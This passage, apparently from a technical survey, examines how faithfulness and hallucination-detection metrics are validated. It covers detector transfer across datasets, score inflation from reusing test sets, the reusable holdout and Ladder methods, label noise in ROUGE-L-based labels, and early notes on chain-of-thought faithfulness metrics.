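Tamber and colleagues tested the same detectors on several datasets. The table gives balanced accuracy on whole summaries. The AggreFact portion contains summaries from T5, BART and PEGASUS, models that predate ChatGPT, while the other two contain summaries from later language models.

| Detector | AggreFact | RAGTruth summaries | TofuEval meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
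| HHEM 1.0 | 78.9 | 53.4 | 56.5 |
| AlignScore-large | 72.7 | 52.8 | 57.4 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 79.9 | 79.4 | 78.8 |

HHEM 1.0 and MiniCheck score about the same on AggreFact but differ by more than 20 points on the other two datasets. The newer generators may explain some of this gap, but the annotators also changed, and TofuEval uses meetings rather than news. Goyal and Durrett's classifiers showed a similar weakness, doing well on other XSum summaries but poorly on CNN/Daily Mail.

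In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) examined five metrics on the validation portion of LLM-AggreFact's 11 datasets. They split RAGTruth into its four original parts, which made 14 datasets. Two of the metrics were prompted judges, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The other three were versions of MiniCheck, from the team that built LLM-AggreFact.

The two best metrics had nearly the same average balanced accuracy, 77.4% for MiniCheck 7B and 76.2% for GPT-4 Turbo, but they often flagged different claims. Godbole and Jia divided the number of claims that both metrics flagged by the number that at least one flagged. If each flags 100 claims and 60 are the same, this overlap is 60/140, or 43%. The actual overlap was below 50% on five of the 14 datasets and below 65% on nine. A developer looking for a summariser's typical errors could therefore reach different conclusions depending on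 the metric.

Metrics with equal balanced accuracy can also err in opposite directions. On ExpertQA, GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68% of the supported claims and caught 53% of the unsupported ones, while MiniCheck 7B's rates were nearly the reverse. On the interview summaries in TofuEval, all five metrics had a balanced accuracy between 68% and 72%. But GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the share of unsupported claims by 12.3 percentage points, and the RoBERTa version of MiniCheck overestimated it by 11.2.

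#### Errors in ranking systems

For each pair of systems, Godbole and Jia checked whether the human labels and the metric's verdicts each showed a statistically significant difference in faithfulness. On average across the eight datasets with responses from at least six systems, GPT-4 Turbo got 26% of the pairs wrong and MiniCheck 7B got 20% wrong.

These errors were milder than the percentages suggest. In each case, a metric either found a significant difference between two systems where the labels showed none, or missed one that the labels showed. No metric scored a system significantly higher when the labels clearly favoured the other. Most pairs were too close for the labels to separate, so the study provides little evidence of how well the metrics rank systems of clearly different quality.

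Tuning and test data can also be separated by generating model, with a threshold chosen on one system's outputs and applied to another's. Godbole and Jia chose a threshold for MiniCheck 7B on each RAGTruth system in turn, then used it to estimate the share of unsupported claims for the other five. The table gives the average error of those estimates in percentage points.

| RAGTruth part | Original threshold | Tuned to match the share of unsupported claims | Tuned for balanced accuracy |
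|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries | 3.9 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Recent news summaries | 3.0 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Question answering | 14.4 | 3.4 | 20.2 |
| Business descriptions | 15.4 | 6.0 | 19.3 |

Tuning the metric for balanced accuracy made every estimate of the share of unsupported claims worse, most likely because such claims are rare. Suppose 5% of claims are unsupported, and a metric catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 15% of the supported claims. Its balanced accuracy is 82.5%, but it flags 18% of all claims, more than three times the true share. Tuning the metric to match the true share directly worked much better and carried over to other systems, although the annotators and labelling rules stayed the same.

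#### Paraphrase and distant evidence

The metrics also shared some weaknesses. Godbole and Jia grouped claims by the proportion of their word pairs that also occurred in the source. The metrics caught only about half of the unsupported claims with high overlap in the summarisation and long-answer datasets. They wrongly flagged more of the supported claims when overlap was low, which puts systems that paraphrase at a disadvantage, as any metric that relies on word overlap does.

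Some metrics divide long documents into chunks and accept a claim if any one chunk supports it. They can fail when the evidence is spread across chunks. If a report names a company's director on page 1 and describes the director's resignation on page 9 without repeating the name, there may be no single chunk that supports the claim that this person resigned.

MiniCheck 7B can read long documents whole, so Godbole and Jia ran it both on whole documents and on documents split into chunks of 500 tokens (words or parts of words). They looked at claims for which no single chunk contained all the word pairs that the claim shared with the document. On eight of 11 datasets, chunking changed more than 10% of the verdicts on these claims from supported to unsupported. Changes in the other direction stayed below 5%. A held-out set of short documents would not reveal this problem, even if every document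 were new.

Godbole and Jia assumed that the human labels were correct, so some of the apparent errors, especially on ExpertQA, may be labelling mistakes.

### Choosing the best of many variants

A test set is no longer held out once developers use its scores to choose or change the metric. Suppose a developer tries 50 variants of a metric, all with a true accuracy of 75%, on the same 500 examples. The standard error of each score is √(0.75 × 0.25/500), or 1.9 percentage points. Some variants will score above 75% by chance, and the developer will choose the one that scores highest. If the variants' scores are independent, the chosen variant's score will be on average about 4.4 points above its true accuracy.

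Five prompts, five thresholds and two sets of worked examples already make 50 variants. Variants that the developer abandoned count too, because their scores helped determine the final choice.

Variants of one metric usually make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the inflation. If every pair of variants has the same correlation ρ, the expected inflation is approximately

E(k) × √(1 − ρ) × √(s(1 − s)/n)

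where s is the true accuracy, n is the number of examples, and E(k) is the expected maximum of k independent standard normal values, or 2.25 for k = 50. To estimate ρ, the developer can count the share d of examples that one variant gets right and the other wrong. For two variants of equal accuracy, ρ = 1 − d/(2s(1 − s)). At 75% accuracy, variants that differ in this way on 15% of examples have a correlation of 0.6.

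| Variants tried | Inflation if ρ = 0 | Inflation if ρ = 0.6 | Inflation if ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.0 points | 1.9 points | 0.9 points |
| 50 | 4.4 points | 2.8 points | 1.4 points |
| 200 | 5.3 points | 3.4 points | 1.7 points |

Even slightly inflated scores matter on a saturated benchmark. The average score on LLM-AggreFact has a standard error of about half a point, so the best of 50 independent variants would gain about 1.1 points by chance, slightly more than the gap between first and fifth place on the leaderboard. The simplest protection is to choose a variant using development data and test only that variant on a separate set.

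Inflation can grow much faster if the developer combines information from earlier scores. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on competition leaderboards in which a participant submits random lists of labels, then submits the majority vote of those that scored at least 50%. With 500 random lists and 500 test labels, the best single list would be expected to score about 57% and the majority vote about 71%, but the majority vote would score 50% on new examples. A developer who combines every prompt change that raised the test score is doing a milder version of this.

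### The reusable holdout

Collecting a new test set for every decision is expensive. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way to use one set repeatedly while limiting what the developer learns from it.

They first demonstrated the problem on data with random labels, where there was nothing to learn. They generated 10,000 training and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random features. They kept the features that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, chose the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training set, and combined them into a classifier. Its true accuracy was 50% because the labels were random, but it scored over 63% on the holdout because they had also used the holdout to choose the features.

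Their remedy, an algorithm called Thresholdout, stands between the developer and the holdout. Applied to variants of a faithfulness metric, it works as follows:

1. The developer submits a variant, and the algorithm computes its accuracy on the development set and on the holdout.
2. The algorithm compares the difference with a threshold, such as 4 percentage points, to which it has added random noise.
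3. If the difference is below the noisy threshold, the algorithm returns the development accuracy. The developer learns only that the two figures are close.
4. If the difference is above it, the algorithm returns the holdout accuracy with some noise added and takes one unit from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering.

For example, if a prompt scores 80% on the development set and 78% on the holdout, the developer would usually get the answer 80%. If it scores 86% and 77%, the developer would get an answer near 77% and use up one unit of the budget. The noise limits how much any single holdout example can influence the answers, so the developer cannot gradually fit the metric to those examples.

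Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as few questions reveal overfitting. But their theorem requires about 25 million examples to keep 50 answers within 5 points of the truth with 95% probability, when up to five questions may reveal overfitting.

They do not intend those settings for direct use. In their experiment with 10,000 holdout examples, a threshold of 4 points and noise of about 1 point were enough to prevent overfitting. A typical faithfulness benchmark is much smaller. With 500 examples in each set, a metric that has not overfitted would have accuracies that differ by more than 4 points about one time in seven, and each of these chance differences would use up part of the budget.

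### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, is designed for leaderboards, where participants mainly need to know their best score. For each submission, it does the following:

1. It computes the submission's accuracy on the hidden labels.
2. It compares that accuracy with the participant's best published score.
3. If the new score is higher by more than a set step, it publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of the step.
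4. Otherwise, it publishes the old score again.

The Ladder hides small changes in the score, so participants cannot use them to choose between variants. In the worst case, publishing every score produces an error that grows with the square root of the number of submissions. Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's error grows only with the cube root of the logarithm of that number.

A second version needs no fixed step and publishes a new score only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. Suppose a new prompt changes 10% of the metric's 500 answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The standard error is then about √(0.10/500), or 1.4 points. A rise from 75% to 76% would not be published, but a rise to 77% would. This is a lenient test, with a significance level of roughly 0.15.

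Blum and Hardt tried this version on 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality competition on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests. The rankings were almost the same as the originals. Because little overfitting had occurred in that contest, the result shows only that the Ladder did not damage a sound ranking. The evidence that it protects against overfitting comes from their simulated attack with random labels, in which the Ladder's scores stayed close to the true values while the ordinary leaderboard's became increasingly inflated.

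The Ladder's protection weakens if one participant uses several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. On a saturated benchmark, the Ladder can also hide real improvements smaller than its step.

### How much reuse has changed rankings

Reusing a test set has sometimes done less harm than these calculations suggest. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had used intensively for almost a decade. They took new images from the same sources and followed the original labelling instructions.

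Accuracy was 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet set, but the models stayed in nearly the same order. Later models lost less than earlier ones, and each additional point on the old set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set. If selection on the old test sets had caused the drop, later models should have lost the most, since their developers had more old scores to learn from. Recht and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to slightly harder images. When they used only the easiest images from their new collection, they recovered the original ImageNet scores almost exactly.

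Similarity between models may help explain why they kept their order. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 ImageNet models and found that two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average, rather than the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. These figures correspond to a correlation of about 0.6, which reduces the inflation by more than a third.

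The size of the reused ImageNet set, 50,000 images, also helped. At 75% accuracy, the best of 50 independent variants would gain 0.4 points by chance on that set, a tenth of the gain on 500 examples. The reassuring result from ImageNet therefore does not carry over to a faithfulness benchmark with a few hundred examples.

The order was also less stable among the top models, which are the ones a saturated benchmark has to distinguish. The best model on the old ImageNet set came third on the new one, and the fourth-best came first, though both models' scores on the new set rounded to 72.2%.

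Recht and colleagues deliberately repeated the original construction, so their method could not have exposed a construction artefact.

### Private and renewed test sets

Benchmark organisers can limit the reuse of test examples by hiding or replacing them. The evidence on whether hiding them delays saturation is weak, because only four of the 60 benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues studied were private.

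FACTS Grounding has both public and private examples. Google DeepMind (2025) moved its second version into a suite of four factuality benchmarks. Kaggle, which Google owns, holds the private examples and tests the leading models. The headline score averages accuracy on the public and private sets, which weakens the protection against developers training on the public examples. If the two sets count equally and such training raises a model's public score by 10 points, the average rises by 5 points. The private score alone would be safer, and a large gap between the two scores would be a warning of such training.

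The private examples keep developers from training their models on the test, but they don't show whether the judges grade answers correctly. The original version used Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judges, and the second version uses newer models. Google DeepMind (2024) combined judges from different families because a judge might favour models related to it. Averaging their scores can reduce this bias but doesn't remove mistakes that all the judges make.

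Google's researchers also tested the original judges on a held-out set to choose the best prompt template. Because they chose the template by its score on that set, the score may be inflated, and validating the judges would require further labelled examples. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* raises the broader concern that Google runs a benchmark that ranks its own models against competitors', and calls for independent replication.

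Vectara updated its hallucination leaderboard by replacing the articles. The earlier set drew on sources such as CNN, the Daily Mail, BBC News and Wikipedia, which earlier research datasets also used. The new set has over 7,700 articles, up from 1,000, according to Plushcap's *Introducing the Next Generation of Vectara's Hallucination Leaderboard*. DEV.co's *Hallucination Leaderboard* reports that Vectara has not released the articles, that it computes the scores itself with HHEM 2.3, and that the last update was in May 2026. Outsiders can run the open HHEM 2.1, but its scores may differ from those of HHEM 2.3.

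Vectara calculates each model's hallucination rate only on the articles the model summarises, and publishes the share it summarises alongside the rate. Readers need both figures because refusing difficult articles can lower a model's rate. Suppose a model would hallucinate on 5% of 800 easy articles and 30% of 200 difficult ones. Its rate would be 10% if it summarised every article, but 5% if it refused all the difficult ones.

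New articles make it less likely that a language model has seen the test. But Vectara still chooses the articles, writes the prompt, trains the detector (HHEM 2.3) and runs the scoring, and new articles do not correct any errors the detector tends to make.

To validate the detector as well, an organiser has to collect new human labels. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) provides such labels in TRIVIA+, a benchmark that includes very long source texts. Current detectors still score well below the ceiling on it, and a simple prompted judge is competitive with more elaborate methods. An organiser could keep such a set private, run each frozen metric on it once, and publish the examples when a new set replaces them.

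## Testing against labels made by a different method

New examples cannot expose a faulty labelling rule if researchers label them with the same rule. Suppose a rule marks long answers as hallucinated even when they are correct, and a detector also tends to flag long answers. The detector will look accurate on the original test set and on every new set labelled by that rule. Orthogonal validation avoids this problem by testing the metric against labels made by an independent method.

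### What independence requires

The second set of labels can contain errors, as long as those errors are unrelated to the metric's scores. Among truly faithful texts, the metric should score mislabeled texts no differently from correctly labeled ones, and the same should hold among truly unfaithful texts. This condition probably holds if annotators mislabel a few texts because they are tired, but it fails if they tend to mislabel heavy paraphrases and the metric relies on word overlap.

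When the condition holds, we can calculate how wrong labels affect AUROC. Let p₁ be the share of truly unfaithful texts among those labelled unfaithful, and p₀ their share among those labelled faithful. Then

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (p₁ − p₀) × (true AUROC − 0.5).

If p₁ is 0.9 and p₀ is 0.1, a metric with a true AUROC of 0.85 has a measured AUROC of 0.78, and one with a true AUROC of 0.75 has a measured AUROC of 0.70. As with accuracy, independent errors narrow the gap between metrics without changing their ranking. They also limit the measured AUROC to 0.90 in this example, and only a metric that shares some of the labels' errors can clearly exceed that limit.

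*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* provides three sets of noisy labels for TRIVIA+ in which the errors depend on the example, and reports that label noise hurts detectors' performance. But label errors that follow the cues a detector relies on can raise its score.

### How answer length affects word-overlap labels

Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, studied a common way of labelling answers for tests of hallucination detectors. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B answer about 11,600 questions from NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD without giving the models any source documents. The labels therefore show whether an answer is correct, not whether it is faithful to a source, but the same labelling problem can arise for both.

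The usual rule compares each answer with a reference answer using ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If this series has m words, the answer a words and the reference r words, then

ROUGE-L F1 = 2m / (a + r).

The rule labels an answer hallucinated if this score is below 0.3. An answer that contains the whole reference has m = r, so it is still labeled hallucinated if it is more than 5.67 times as long as the reference. With a one-word reference, every answer of six words or more is labeled hallucinated.

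One question asks when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, and the reference is "1813". The correct answer "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813" has 12 words and scores 2/13, or 0.15, so the rule labels it hallucinated. Another question asks how many episodes a television season has. The reference is "24 episodes", and the wrong answer "23 episodes" scores 0.5 and passes.

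Answer length also affects some detectors that researchers test on these labels. Eigenscore measures how much a model's internal states vary across several sampled answers. eRank measures how many dimensions the internal states spread over within a single answer. eRank cannot exceed the number of tokens in the answer, so it tends to grow with length. For Mistral, the correlation with answer length was 0.89 for Eigenscore, 0.80 for eRank, and 0.63 for semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning.

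Janiak and colleagues relabelled the answers by giving GPT-4o-mini the question, the reference and the answer, and prompting it to classify the answer as correct or incorrect. They counted refusals as hallucinations. The table gives AUROCs for Mistral on NQ-Open, with no worked examples in the prompt. Perplexity is higher when the model assigns lower probability to the words of its own answer.

| Method | ROUGE-L labels | Judge's labels | Maximum on ROUGE-L labels if their errors were independent |
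|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length alone | 0.934 | 0.634 | 0.59 |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 | 0.62 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 | 0.61 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.56 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 0.65 |

The last column applies the AUROC formula, treating the judge's labels as true. ROUGE-L labelled 92.2% of these answers as hallucinated, and the judge labelled 61.0%. So at most 66% (61.0/92.2) of the answers ROUGE-L flagged were hallucinated by the judge's standard. If ROUGE-L's errors were independent, even a perfect detector could not score above about 0.83. All five methods scored higher, including answer length, which uses no information about what the answer says.

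The labels also changed the ranking. Semantic entropy came last of the four detectors on the ROUGE-L labels and first on the judge's.

#### Checking the headline figure

The paper's headline result is a performance drop of up to 45.9%, the figure for Perplexity, which fell from 0.852 to 0.584. Janiak and colleagues calculated this percentage by dividing the difference, 0.268, by the lower score. Dividing by the original score gives 31.5%. They divided by the original score in another comparison, so the paper's percentages are not all comparable.

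The two percentages are not very informative because they are not adjusted for the chance level of 0.5. Perplexity's margin over chance fell by about three quarters, from 0.352 to 0.084.

This was also the largest drop among 36 comparisons (six detectors, two models and three collections). The AUROC fell in 28 of them and rose in eight. For Llama, Perplexity's average over the three collections rose from 0.715 to 0.725. The paper's conclusion that performance drops steeply "across all methods" is therefore too strong.

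The falls may also be understated because the researchers seem to have reversed any detector score whose AUROC came out below chance. None of the 108 AUROCs for prompts without worked examples is below 0.5, although 16 are 0.54 or lower. The researchers expected a low eRank to indicate hallucination, but long answers have a high eRank, and ROUGE-L labels long answers as hallucinated. The 0.925 therefore probably comes from treating a high eRank as a sign of hallucination. If they chose the direction separately for each set of labels, a detector's high scores could indicate hallucination under one set and its absence under the other, and the detector would still appear to beat chance on both.

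#### Length as a real cue

Averaged over the three collections, length alone beat all six detectors on the ROUGE-L labels, scoring 0.79 for Llama and 0.91 for Mistral. It still predicted errors on the judge's labels, but less well, scoring 0.64 for both models. Semantic entropy led on those labels, with 0.76 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral.

When the prompt included five worked examples, the average length of ten sampled answers did better, scoring 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral on the judge's labels. Average length scored higher than Eigenscore for Mistral but lower than semantic entropy for both models.

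Wrong answers tend to be longer in this setting. When Janiak and colleagues asked for concise answers, wrong answers averaged more than twice the length of correct ones. When they asked for long answers, wrong and correct answers had almost the same average length, and accuracy fell from 70% to 60%. A detector that relies on length may therefore work with one prompt and fail with another.

Replacing ROUGE-L with another automatic similarity measure would not solve the problem. Of the five measures the researchers compared with the judge's labels, ROUGE-L had the highest AUROC, at 0.88 for Llama and 0.83 for Mistral. BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meanings, reached 0.77 and 0.73. ROUGE-L ranked the answers fairly well, so part of the problem comes from applying a fixed threshold of 0.3 to answers of very different lengths.

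### The human check

Janiak and colleagues had three unpaid volunteers from their personal networks grade 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open questions. The volunteers agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The table compares both sets of automatic labels with the human verdicts. The values in the last column match Cohen's kappa, although the paper calls them "agreement".

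| Labels | Precision for hallucinations | Recall | F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L below 0.3 | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.565 | 0.142 |
| GPT-4o-mini judge | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.832 | 0.723 |

These figures fit a sample with 70 hallucinated and 130 correct answers. Both methods caught 67 of the 70. But ROUGE-L also flagged 100 of the 130 correct answers, while the judge flagged 24.

The researchers deliberately built the sample around answers on which ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed, so it does not represent the whole dataset. The judge accepted 54.5% of the answers in the sample, compared with 39.0% of all Mistral's NQ-Open answers when the model was given no worked examples and 35.8% when it was given some.

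Two sets of labels can differ in accuracy only where they conflict, so a sample with a higher share of conflicts than the full dataset exaggerates the difference between them. If the judge is right in 80% of conflicts and the other labels are right in the remaining 20%, the judge leads by 60 points on those examples. If conflicts make up a third of the dataset, it leads by only 20 points overall.

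The study gives good evidence that the judge's labels are better than ROUGE-L's, but the precision and kappa values it reports do not apply to the full set. The judge was wrong about 24 of the 91 answers it flagged. If a detector built on a similar language model makes the same mistakes, it will score too high against the judge's labels.

### Other sources of labels

Researchers can obtain labels in several other ways, each with its own blind spots.

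| Source of labels | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| New human annotation | Accuracy on ordinary texts, including errors that nobody anticipated | Mistakes that come from the annotators' instructions |
| Minimal edits by people | Whether the score falls when someone adds one known error | Accuracy on the errors that models usually make |
| Errors graded by severity | Whether the score keeps falling as errors accumulate | Whether the metric weighs errors as a reader would |
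| Complete structured records | Whether specific claims are right, and which facts the text omits | Errors of types that the records do not cover |

New annotators can repeat old mistakes if they follow the old instructions. Human labels are also least reliable on difficult examples. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) cites a check from *TRUE* that found annotation errors in 35 of 80 examples that its three best metrics had all misclassified. The error rate across all of *TRUE* would be lower, since these 80 examples were the most likely to have wrong labels.

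#### Minimally edited pairs

In *BUMP*, the label comes from a person's deliberate edit. For example, one news summary says two football clubs want more "homegrown players", and the edited version says "foreign players". The two versions have the same length and almost the same wording, so neither length nor overall wording can explain a large difference in score. Some original summaries may already contain errors, but the edited version is still less faithful.

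Crowd workers wrote 889 such edits to 200 summaries of CNN/Daily Mail stories. For 693 edits, the instructions specified one of seven types of error, such as a wrong person, action, time or place. For the other 196, the workers could introduce any error. The researchers checked the edits and corrected the error type in the 16% of specified cases where a worker had introduced the wrong one.

Metrics had AUROCs from 0.50 to 0.70 on these summaries, compared with 0.70 to 0.84 on other benchmarks. They were particularly poor at detecting errors built from information already in the article.

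Pairs also let researchers measure consistency, the share of pairs in which the edited summary gets the lower score. Suppose a metric gives one original summary 0.9 and its edited version 0.8, and a second original 0.5 and its edited version 0.4. Its consistency is 100%, but its AUROC is only 0.75 because it scores the first edited summary above the second original. The most consistent metrics in *BUMP*, BARTScore and CoCo, tended to have low AUROCs. Consistency is useful for comparing versions of one text, but a high AUROC matters more for finding the unfaithful texts in a mixed collection.

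The pairs are less independent of some metrics than of others. For example, some of the workers' edits resemble the rule-made errors FactCC was trained on. Edits can also introduce new artefacts, as when one worker changed "St Louis was hit Tuesday by flash floods" to the ungrammatical "St Louis pummeled Tuesday by flash floods". A text-only control would show how often such clues reveal the edited version. The summarisation models in the study also assigned lower probability to the edited summaries than to model-written ones, so a low score on the edited summaries does not necessarily mean a low score on real model output.

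#### Errors graded by severity

Gharsallah and colleagues tested whether metrics can tell slightly wrong answers from badly wrong ones. They took 100 questions with paragraph-length reference answers from Google's Natural Questions dataset. A language model paraphrased each answer, ranked its facts by importance, and then changed more of them at each of four steps. This produced five versions of every answer, from fully correct to mostly wrong.

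They compared the metrics' scores with the five levels using Kendall's tau, which measures how well the scores put the versions in order. A tau of −1 is perfect here, because scores should fall as errors accumulate. The table also gives the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the scores follow a straight line across the levels.

| Metric | Model | Kendall's tau | Pearson correlation |
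|---|---|---|---|
| RAGAS factual correctness | GPT-4o-mini | −0.95 | −0.87 |
| Claim splitting with an entailment model | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.94 | −0.83 |
| Prompted judge | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.86 | −0.74 |
| Prompted judge | Qwen2.5 7B | −0.72 | −0.63 |

The RAGAS toolkit's factual-correctness metric splits the answer and the reference into claims and counts how many match. Gharsallah and colleagues conclude that such methods detect factual errors better than prompted judges. The two Llama rows support this conclusion because they use the same language model in different ways.

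However, the severity levels resemble how the winning metrics compute their scores. A higher level means more facts have changed, and a claim-splitting metric measures the share of claims that still match. The RAGAS score fell from 1 to about 0.2, which the researchers note is close to the 20% of facts their procedure leaves unchanged. The labels therefore favour metrics that count every fact equally.

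The published example shows why a judge might reasonably behave differently. The question is who the United States won its independence from. The first three altered versions change dates and other details, but still say that the colonies were no longer under British rule. Only the last changes this to "Spanish rule". A judge that mainly scores whether the answer is right could give the first three similar scores, and the test would penalise it for that.

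The human check covered 20 questions. Two evaluators compared the model's altered answers with an expert's versions, without knowing which was which, and found most pairs equally good. But the evaluators' agreement with each other was low (kappa = 0.11), so their verdicts are weak evidence that the levels match how people judge severity. A stronger test would be to have people rank the five versions without being told the intended order.

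#### Labels from complete records

In some fields, a database contains all the facts a text should report. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) uses timing data from Formula 1 races to create 7,253 questions in English, Spanish and Portuguese, mostly about tyre strategy, pit stops and defensive driving. For each question, a program derives the relevant facts, such as the lap of a pit stop. A language model extracts the claims from an answer, and another program checks them against the facts.

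This gives two scores. Precision is the share of claims that the data supports, and coverage is the share of the relevant facts that the answer states correctly. The table shows some results from a test sample of 207 questions, with F1 calculated from precision and coverage.

| Model | Language | Precision | Coverage | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | Portuguese | 0.887 | 0.462 | 0.608 |
| GPT-5.5 | Portuguese | 0.886 | 0.511 | 0.648 |
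| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Portuguese | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.829 |
| Grok 4.3 | English | 0.878 | 0.838 | 0.858 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | English | 0.897 | 0.730 | 0.805 |

In Portuguese, Grok 4.3 had the highest precision of the six models, by 0.001, and the lowest F1. This is the paper's main finding, but it holds only in Portuguese. In English, Grok had the highest F1, although a content filter had blocked 71 of its questions. The weather forecasts that Santillana used as a second test showed the same gap between precision and coverage, but it was smaller.

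A metric that checks only precision favours texts that say little, since an answer whose only claim is correct scores 1.0. But such an answer is faithful to its source. Coverage is a different property, and anyone who needs informative answers should report it separately.

Checking answers against records avoids annotators' mistakes, but only for the types of claim that the program recognises. One answer named a driver and credited him with a gain in the title fight, neither of which was in the data the model had received. The extraction step ignored both additions, so the answer got a perfect score. The extraction model can also introduce errors. When Santillana replaced it with a model from another developer, the ranking of systems stayed the same and the scores for individual answers had a correlation of 0.82. With a rule-based extractor, used only in English, the correlation was 0.50.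 No people checked the results.

Using records also doesn't prevent a benchmark from saturating when the metric and the data are built alike. Santillana trained small models on template answers generated from the same kinds of facts that the scoring program looks for. Even a model with a billion parameters reached an F1 of 0.98 in English, higher than any of the large models. Santillana warns that these small models may have learned to imitate the templates.

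### Resolving conflicts between two sets of labels

When two sources of labels disagree, people have to decide which is right. Checking every example is expensive, but a researcher can estimate the accuracy of both sources from a sample:

1. Divide the examples into four groups: both sources say unfaithful, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does.
2. Draw a random sample from each group, with extra examples from the two groups where the sources conflict.
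3. Mix the samples and have at least two people label each example without seeing either source's label, the metric's score or the group. Let them mark an example as unclear, and report how many they mark.
4. Weight each group's results by its share of the full dataset.

The agreement groups are needed because both sources can make the same mistake. The corrections by Seo and colleagues and by Nahum and colleagues could not reveal such shared mistakes.

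Suppose a benchmark has 4,000 answers labeled by a word-overlap rule and a language-model judge. People check 300 of them and find no unclear cases.

| Group | Answers in the benchmark | Answers checked | Unfaithful according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say unfaithful | 1,000 | 50 | 46 |
| Only the overlap rule does | 1,200 | 100 | 10 |
| Only the judge does | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Neither does | 1,700 | 50 | 1 |

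The overlap rule is right about 145 of the 300 checked answers (48%), and the judge is right about 245 (82%). Both percentages underestimate accuracy on the full benchmark because conflicts make up two thirds of the checked answers but only about a third of the benchmark.

To correct this, let N be the size of the benchmark, N_g the size of group g, and a_g a source's accuracy on the checked answers in that group. The weighted accuracy is

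accuracy = Σ (N_g / N) × a_g.

For the judge, this is 0.25 × 0.92 + 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.025 × 0.60 + 0.425 × 0.98, or 93%. The overlap rule's weighted accuracy is 69%. If n_g is the number of answers checked in group g, the standard error is

SE = √( Σ (N_g / N)² × a_g(1 − a_g) / n_g ),

which is 1.6 percentage points for both sources. The judge's 95% interval runs from about 90% to 96%.

The researcher can then score the metric itself on the human labels, giving each checked answer a weight of N_g/n_g. An answer on which neither source reported a problem has a weight of 34, and one that only the judge flagged has a weight of 1. For AUROC, each pair of an unfaithful and a faithful answer counts in proportion to the product of their weights:

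weighted AUROC = Σ wᵢwⱼ × [metric ranks i as more suspect than j] / Σ wᵢwⱼ

where i runs over the unfaithful answers and j over the faithful ones. The bracket is 1 if the ranking is right, 0 if it is wrong and 0.5 for a tie. Large weights make the estimate less precise, so the researcher should bootstrap it by resampling within each group. If the interval is too wide to compare metrics, people need to check more answers in the groups with the largest weights.

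The researcher can use the same checked answers to test whether the judge's labels are independent of the metric. Among answers that people called faithful, the researcher compares the metric's weighted average score for those the judge labelled correctly with its weighted average for those the judge got wrong. If the two averages clearly differ, the judge's errors are related to the metric's scores, so the judge's labels should not be the basis for validating that metric. The researcher should repeat the comparison for the unfaithful answers, and for any cue the metric is likely to use, such as length.

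## Validating metrics for the faithfulness of stated reasoning

An annotator can label source faithfulness by comparing a text with its source, but labeling reasoning faithfulness would require comparing a chain of thought with the process that produced the answer, which nobody can read directly. Researchers instead use indirect methods, each of which rests on an assumption.

| Source of labels | Method | Assumption |
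|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | People read the chain of thought and look for signs of unfaithfulness | Unfaithful reasoning looks different from faithful reasoning |
| Planted hint | Researchers add a hint to the prompt and select cases where the model switches to the hinted answer | A chain that does not mention the hint is unfaithful |
| Edited knowledge | Researchers change a fact the model relies on, then write one explanation that matches the change and one that does not | The edit worked, and the model used the new fact |

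Many metrics use interventions similar to those used to label validation data, though these labels can look more objective than human judgement. Suppose a researcher replaces each chain of thought with dots, labels it unfaithful if the answer stays the same, and then tests a metric that deletes one step at a time. Both the label and the metric depend on how easily the answer changes. On an easy question, the answer will stay the same under both interventions, so the metric will agree with the label even if the chain accurately describes how the model reached its answer.

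*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) reports on a detector whose scores correlated at 0.87 with those of a step-deleting metric but which performed at chance against human labels. A researcher who used the metric's scores as labels would have thought the detector was excellent.

### What the annotators of FaithCoT-Bench looked for

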